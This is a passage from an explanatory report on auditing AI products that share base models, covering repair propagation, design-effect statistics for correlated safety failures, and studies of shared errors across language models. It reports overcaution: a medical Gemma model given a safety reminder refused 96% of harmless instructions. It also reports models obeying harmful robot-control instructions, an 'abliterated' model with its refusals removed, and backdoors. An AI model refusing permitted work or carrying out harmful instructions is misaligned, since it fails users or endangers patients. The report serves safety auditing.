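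The reply works best for hosted models, because products such as Acorn get the repair without any work by their makers. But some companies stay on an old version, as some of AI Ping's customers did with Qwen2.5-72B. The developer also has to check that the repair doesn't create new problems, since every customer would receive those too.

Cedar's developer has to repair its own copy of Nova. It must first learn about the flaw, then download the repaired Nova and repeat the fine-tuning. As a shortcut, it could calculate the difference between the old and repaired versions of Nova and add it to Cedar's weights, much as in merging. But Cedar's weights have changed since the copy was made, so the developer would have to test whether the repair still worked.

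Many companies may never hear about the flaw. Nguyen and colleagues point out that ordinary software has tools that warn developers about known flaws in the packages they use, but similar tools for models are immature or don't exist. Hugging Face shows its warnings on the model's page but doesn't send them to code that already uses the model.

Companies also seldom trace a model's ancestry very far. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of people who publish models and people who use them in software. Only 27.9% of the publishers and 31.4% of the users trace a model's lineage beyond its immediate parent. If Cedar's developer had started from someone else's derivative of Nova, it might not have realised that a warning about Nova was relevant. These figures are rough because the survey had only 145 respondents.

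Suppose 24 of the 40 products on base A use the hosted model and 16 run downloaded copies. The developer repairs the hosted model after a week, which protects all 24. The 16 downloaded copies stay vulnerable until someone updates them. If a tenth of the copies still vulnerable get the repair each month, 0.9¹², or 28%, remain vulnerable after a year, which is four or five products.

Unsafe files are an exception, because one repair can protect many downloaded models. Nguyen and colleagues found that projects built with different AI frameworks often rely on the same few functions to download and load models. Making those functions reject unsafe files by default would protect every project that installs the update, whatever its base model. The update would not fix backdoors or jailbreak vulnerabilities, which are in the weights.

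An auditor's list of the products built on each base model should therefore show which use a hosted model and which run their own copy, with the version and the date of the last update. When someone finds a flaw, the companies running their own copies need a direct warning.

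## What testing many products says about safety

Products built on the same base model tend to pass or fail safety tests together. If 50 products pass a test but share a few base models, their results are weaker evidence that products on the market are safe than 50 passes from unrelated models would be.

### What a fiftieth product adds

Suppose an auditor draws 50 products from a large market, ten built on each of five base models, and gives them all the same test. Let q be the share of all products in the market that would fail it. If the auditor records a failure as 1 and a pass as 0, each result has a variance of σ² = q(1 − q).

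The within-base correlation, ρ, measures how much more alike two results are when the products share a base. It is 0 if sharing a base makes no difference and 1 if products on the same base always get the same result. Two results from the same base have covariance ρσ².

With m products per base, each of the n products has m − 1 others on its base. The variance of the total number of failures is therefore

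nσ² + n(m − 1)ρσ².

Dividing by n² gives the variance of the measured failure rate:

(σ²/n) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

For independent products it would be σ²/n, so the n products count as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Survey statisticians call 1 + (m − 1)ρ the design effect. If ρ is 0.6, the 50 products count as 50/6.4, or about 8. If ρ is 0.1, they count as 50/1.9, or about 26.

The same formula shows how quickly one base runs out of new information:

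| Products tested on one base | Count as, if ρ = 0.1 | Count as, if ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.82 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 2.50 | 1.36 |
| 9 | 5.00 | 1.55 |
| 10 | 5.26 | 1.56 |
| No limit | 10.00 | 1.67 |

If the fiftieth product shares a base with nine the auditor has already tested, it adds 0.26 of an independent result when ρ is 0.1 and only 0.01 when ρ is 0.6. A product on an untested base would add one full independent result. When the bases have unequal numbers of products, n/N₂ replaces m, where N₂ is the effective number of base models among the tested products.

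If none of n independent products fails, the 95% upper bound on the market's failure rate is the rate at which a clean result would still have a 5% chance:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This gives about 6% for 50 independent results, 11% for 26 and 32% for 8. An auditor who ignored the shared bases would report 6% instead of 32%.

The last two bounds are approximations, because the chance of a clean result also depends on how failures cluster. If ρ is 0.6 because products that share a base all get the same result on 60% of bases and fail independently on the rest, the bound is about 18%. If ρ is 0.6 because some bases have a flaw that affects 73% of their products and the other bases have no flaw, the bound is about 33%.

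### Measuring the within-base correlation

To measure ρ, the auditor needs at least two products on each of several bases, and has to give them all the same set of tests. Let f be the average failure rate, s the share of same-base comparisons in which both products fail a test, and d the same share for products on different bases. Then

ρ = (s − d) / (f − d).

If products fail 20% of the tests, and both products in a pair fail in 14% of same-base comparisons and 5% of the others (d), then ρ is (0.14 − 0.05)/(0.20 − 0.05), or 0.6. Subtracting d removes the effect of hard tests, which many products fail whatever their base. If d were 10%, ρ would be 0.4.

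An estimate of the correlation from five bases is very rough, so the auditor should report results for a range of values. The correlation also differs between kinds of failure. It should be close to 1 for a backdoor in the base's weights, and lower for harmful answers that some companies filter out.

### Programs written separately that failed together

The formulas so far treat different bases as independent. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested a similar assumption about software in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Engineers had proposed that several teams write the same program separately and that the programs vote on each answer. This works best if the programs fail on different inputs.

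Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran every program on a million random inputs. Each program was right more than 99% of the time, but at least two failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, there would have been about 126 such inputs, given their individual failure rates. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

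The students had made some of the same mistakes. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student checked for only one of these. Using students from two universities didn't prevent this, since all the common faults Knight and Leveson had found by then involved programs from both. They cautioned that the result might not extend to other programming problems.

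Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the same problem to AI coding agents (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). There were 429 inputs on which at least two of the 48 working programs failed together, compared with 115 expected. Many of the faulty programs used the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them. Among pairs of programs that both had failures, 65% of pairs from the same agent failed on exactly the same inputs, as did 55% of pairs from different agents.

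Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 per million for single programs to 131 for groups of three. However, one very bad program caused more than half of the failures, and the other two programs in its group could outvote it.

### Do different base models make different mistakes?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On the other, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they don't measure how often models fail together and are not values of ρ.

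On the larger leaderboard, models from the same company agreed about 7 percentage points more often, and so did models with the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more, even across companies. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. Some of the agreement between models from different companies may therefore come from undisclosed shared base models.

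In September 2026, Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to predict which models make the same mistakes. They studied all 703 pairs of 38 models from 20 providers. For each pair, they used file compression to measure how much structure the two models' answers to open-ended questions had in common. If C(x) is the compressed size of answer x, and xy is the two answers joined together, the distance is

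(C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y)).

Two answers that compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately, and to 800 bytes together, have a distance of 0.8. If they compress to 560 bytes together, the distance is only 0.32 because they share much more. Tieman and Markou then removed the part of the distance that came only from the answers' length and mix of characters.

Pairs of models with a greater remaining distance shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, after the researchers allowed for ability and similarity of meaning, though the average correlation was modest (−0.22). When groups of five models chosen for this kind of diversity answered by majority vote, they got 11.4 of every 100 questions wrong, compared with 12.7 for other equally capable groups. Tieman and Markou argue that the number of providers or model families is a poor guide to whether models will fail together.

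*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, November 2026) seems to support them. The study asked 15 open models for rough numerical estimates and compared their average errors on each question. Errors had a correlation of 0.833 for pairs from the same family and 0.825 for other pairs, a difference well within chance. But *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) found a clear difference among 17 models that answer questions about images: 0.67 within families and 0.53 between them.

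These correlations include the effect of hard questions. If r₁ is the correlation within a group and r₂ the correlation between groups, a rough conversion that removes this effect is

ρ = (r₁ − r₂) / (1 − r₂).

| Pairs compared | Within the group | Between groups | Implied ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 0.833 | 0.825 | 0.05 |
| Same generation of a family (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 0.871 | 0.824 | 0.27 |
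| Same family (Bugaud) | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Single answers from the same model (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 0.906 | 0.591 | 0.77 |

Much of the conflict probably comes from different uses of the word "family". Fortuna and Bertalanič's families consist mostly of models of different sizes or generations, such as Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B, which normally have separate weights. But at least four of Bugaud's 15 same-family pairs share a base model, because they are fine-tuned versions of one Qwen model or one Molmo model with different prompts. The number of models also matters, because Kim and colleagues had about 60,000 pairs on the larger leaderboard, enough to detect a small difference, while Fortuna and Bertalanič had 105.

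The last row of the table is closest to the case of two wrappers around one model. It suggests that ρ can be high when the answers differ only by chance. But none of these studies measured safety failures, so an auditor should treat the values as a plausible range rather than copy them into the formula.

All four studies found that models from different developers share many errors, and other tests have shown the same. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among three companies' models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By the design-effect formula, the three models count as 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 count as 2.1. In *The ORCA Benchmark*, by Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues (2025), five chatbots tested through their own websites often failed the same everyday calculations, with correlations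 of about 0.40 to 0.65, but they differed in the kinds of mistakes they made.

A clean result in a safety audit covers only the tests the auditor ran. Fifty products built on 50 different base models might all refuse one dangerous request and all comply with another that nobody tried. To find that failure, the auditor would need to add new tests rather than more products.

Shared errors can also affect the grading, because many auditors use one model to judge the answers of others. Kim and colleagues found that a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake. The effect was often stronger for models from the judge's own company. An auditor should therefore choose a judge with a different base model from the products and check a sample of its decisions by hand.

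### Safety differences between products on one base

Recent measurements show that ρ is not 1, because companies can make a model more or less safe when they adapt it. Testing one product per base is therefore not enough.

In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) tested public fine-tuned versions of Meta's Llama-3.2-1B for harmful answers and for help with cyberattacks. The table compares five of them with Meta's own chat version.

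| Fine-tuned version | Change in general safety | Change in cyber safety |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | 14.2 points worse | 29.9 points worse |
| Instruct-v2-FC | 5.7 points worse | 4.3 points better |
| CyberXP_Agent | 2.0 points worse | 16.2 points better |
| Abliterated | 1.9 points worse | 0.7 points better |
| Vikhr-Instruct | 6.2 points better | 11.6 points better |

Six of the seven fine-tuned versions in the Llama group were less safe on the general tests. A version's name or purpose didn't reliably indicate how much its safety had changed. "Abliterated" usually means that someone has removed a model's refusals, yet the abliterated version scored almost the same as Meta's. The researchers deliberately chose varied models, including unsafe ones, so a random sample would probably differ less.

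The derivatives still had enough in common that one small change to their weights, based on Meta's chat version, raised their general safety scores by an average of 8.5 points. Han and Takahashi applied the same change to all of them without retraining.

Medical models show how hard it is to predict whether fine-tuning will make a model more or less safe. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), medical fine-tuning lowered the safety score of Qwen3-8B from 5.60 to 4.50 and that of Qwen3-32B from 6.40 to 4.85. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) also reports that a medical version of Qwen3-8B did worse than the original on all six safety measures.

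In a larger comparison, *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) put 72 models in control of a simulated hospital robot and gave them 270 harmful instructions, such as ignoring an emergency alarm. Seven of the 14 medical models carried out fewer harmful instructions than their general-purpose counterparts.

Nakao and Takemoto also estimated how much a model's family affected its safety. Across all 72 models, the differences between families looked large, with average violation rates of 13.5% for Claude and 80.7% for Llama. Among open-weight models, however, the correlation within families fell below 0.001 once the researchers controlled for model size and release date. An auditor shouldn't use this figure as ρ, because products on the same base share its size and age, so the adjustment removes part of what makes their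 results alike. The estimate also rests on only four families.

The choice of test can reverse a result. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes a Llama model fine-tuned on mathematics problems that gave fewer harmful answers than the original on one safety benchmark and more on another. A product that looks safer than its base may therefore be safer only on the tests the auditor chose.

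Nakao and Takemoto also tried reminding the 17 least safe models, in their prompts, to behave responsibly. The average violation rate fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%, and the change for individual models ranged from a 13-point fall to a 3-point rise. With the reminder, one medical version of Google's Gemma refused 96% of harmless instructions, up from 7%, which would make it useless in a hospital robot.

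*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) compared general models, medical models and separate safety filters on 1,100 high-risk medical questions, and found that each failed in different ways. An auditor should test the finished product with its filters switched on, since results for the model alone may not apply to it.

### Dividing a small test budget

The auditor has to cover many bases, because products on one base tend to repeat each other's results, and several products on some bases, because companies' changes can make one product much less safe than another. If the market has more bases than the auditor can afford to cover, a useful number of products per base is

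m = √(c(1 − ρ)/ρ),

where c is the cost of adding a new base, apart from the product tests themselves, divided by the cost of testing one product. This number gives the most independent results for the money. If c is 2, m is about 1 when ρ is 0.6 and about 4 when ρ is 0.1.

In the earlier example, 100 products run on six base models, so an auditor with enough money for 20 product tests can cover every base. The auditor can divide the budget in three steps:

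1. Test two products on each base, the one with the most users and the one whose maker has changed the model most. This takes 12 tests.
2. For each base, multiply its share of users by the difference between the two products' failure rates.
3. Give the remaining eight tests to the bases with the highest results, roughly in proportion.

The failure rates below are invented.

| Base | Products | Share of users | Failure rates of first two | Users × difference | Extra tests | Total tests |
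|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 20% | 8% and 20% | 240 | 5 | 7 |
| B | 25 | 10% | 5% and 7% | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 15 | 5% | 6% and 10% | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| D | 10 | 3% | 9% and 19% | 30 | 0 | 2 |
| E | 5 | 60% | 4% and 8% | 240 | 3 | 5 |
| F | 5 | 2% | 10% and 16% | 12 | 0 | 2 |

Bases A and E have equal scores, so each would get four extra tests. But base E has only five products, so three extra tests cover them all and the fourth goes to A. Testing two products gives only a crude idea of how much the products on a base differ. If the auditor knows that a company has removed the refusals from a product's model, the auditor should test that product whatever its base's score.

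Picking 20 of the 100 products at random would be worse, because it would have an 80% chance of missing the very popular product on base E and a 32% chance of missing base F. If some products have no identified base, the auditor should test the most popular of them individually.

The auditor can also divide each test between shared prompts and new ones. If a test has 200 prompts, 100 can be the same for every product, which makes the failure rates comparable. The other 100 can be new each time, so that the 20 tests cover 2,100 different prompts instead of 200. When a product fails on a new prompt, the auditor can send that prompt to the other products on the same base and to one product on each of the other bases. This takes only a few extra requests and shows whether the failure is specific to the product, shared by products on its base or common to models in general.
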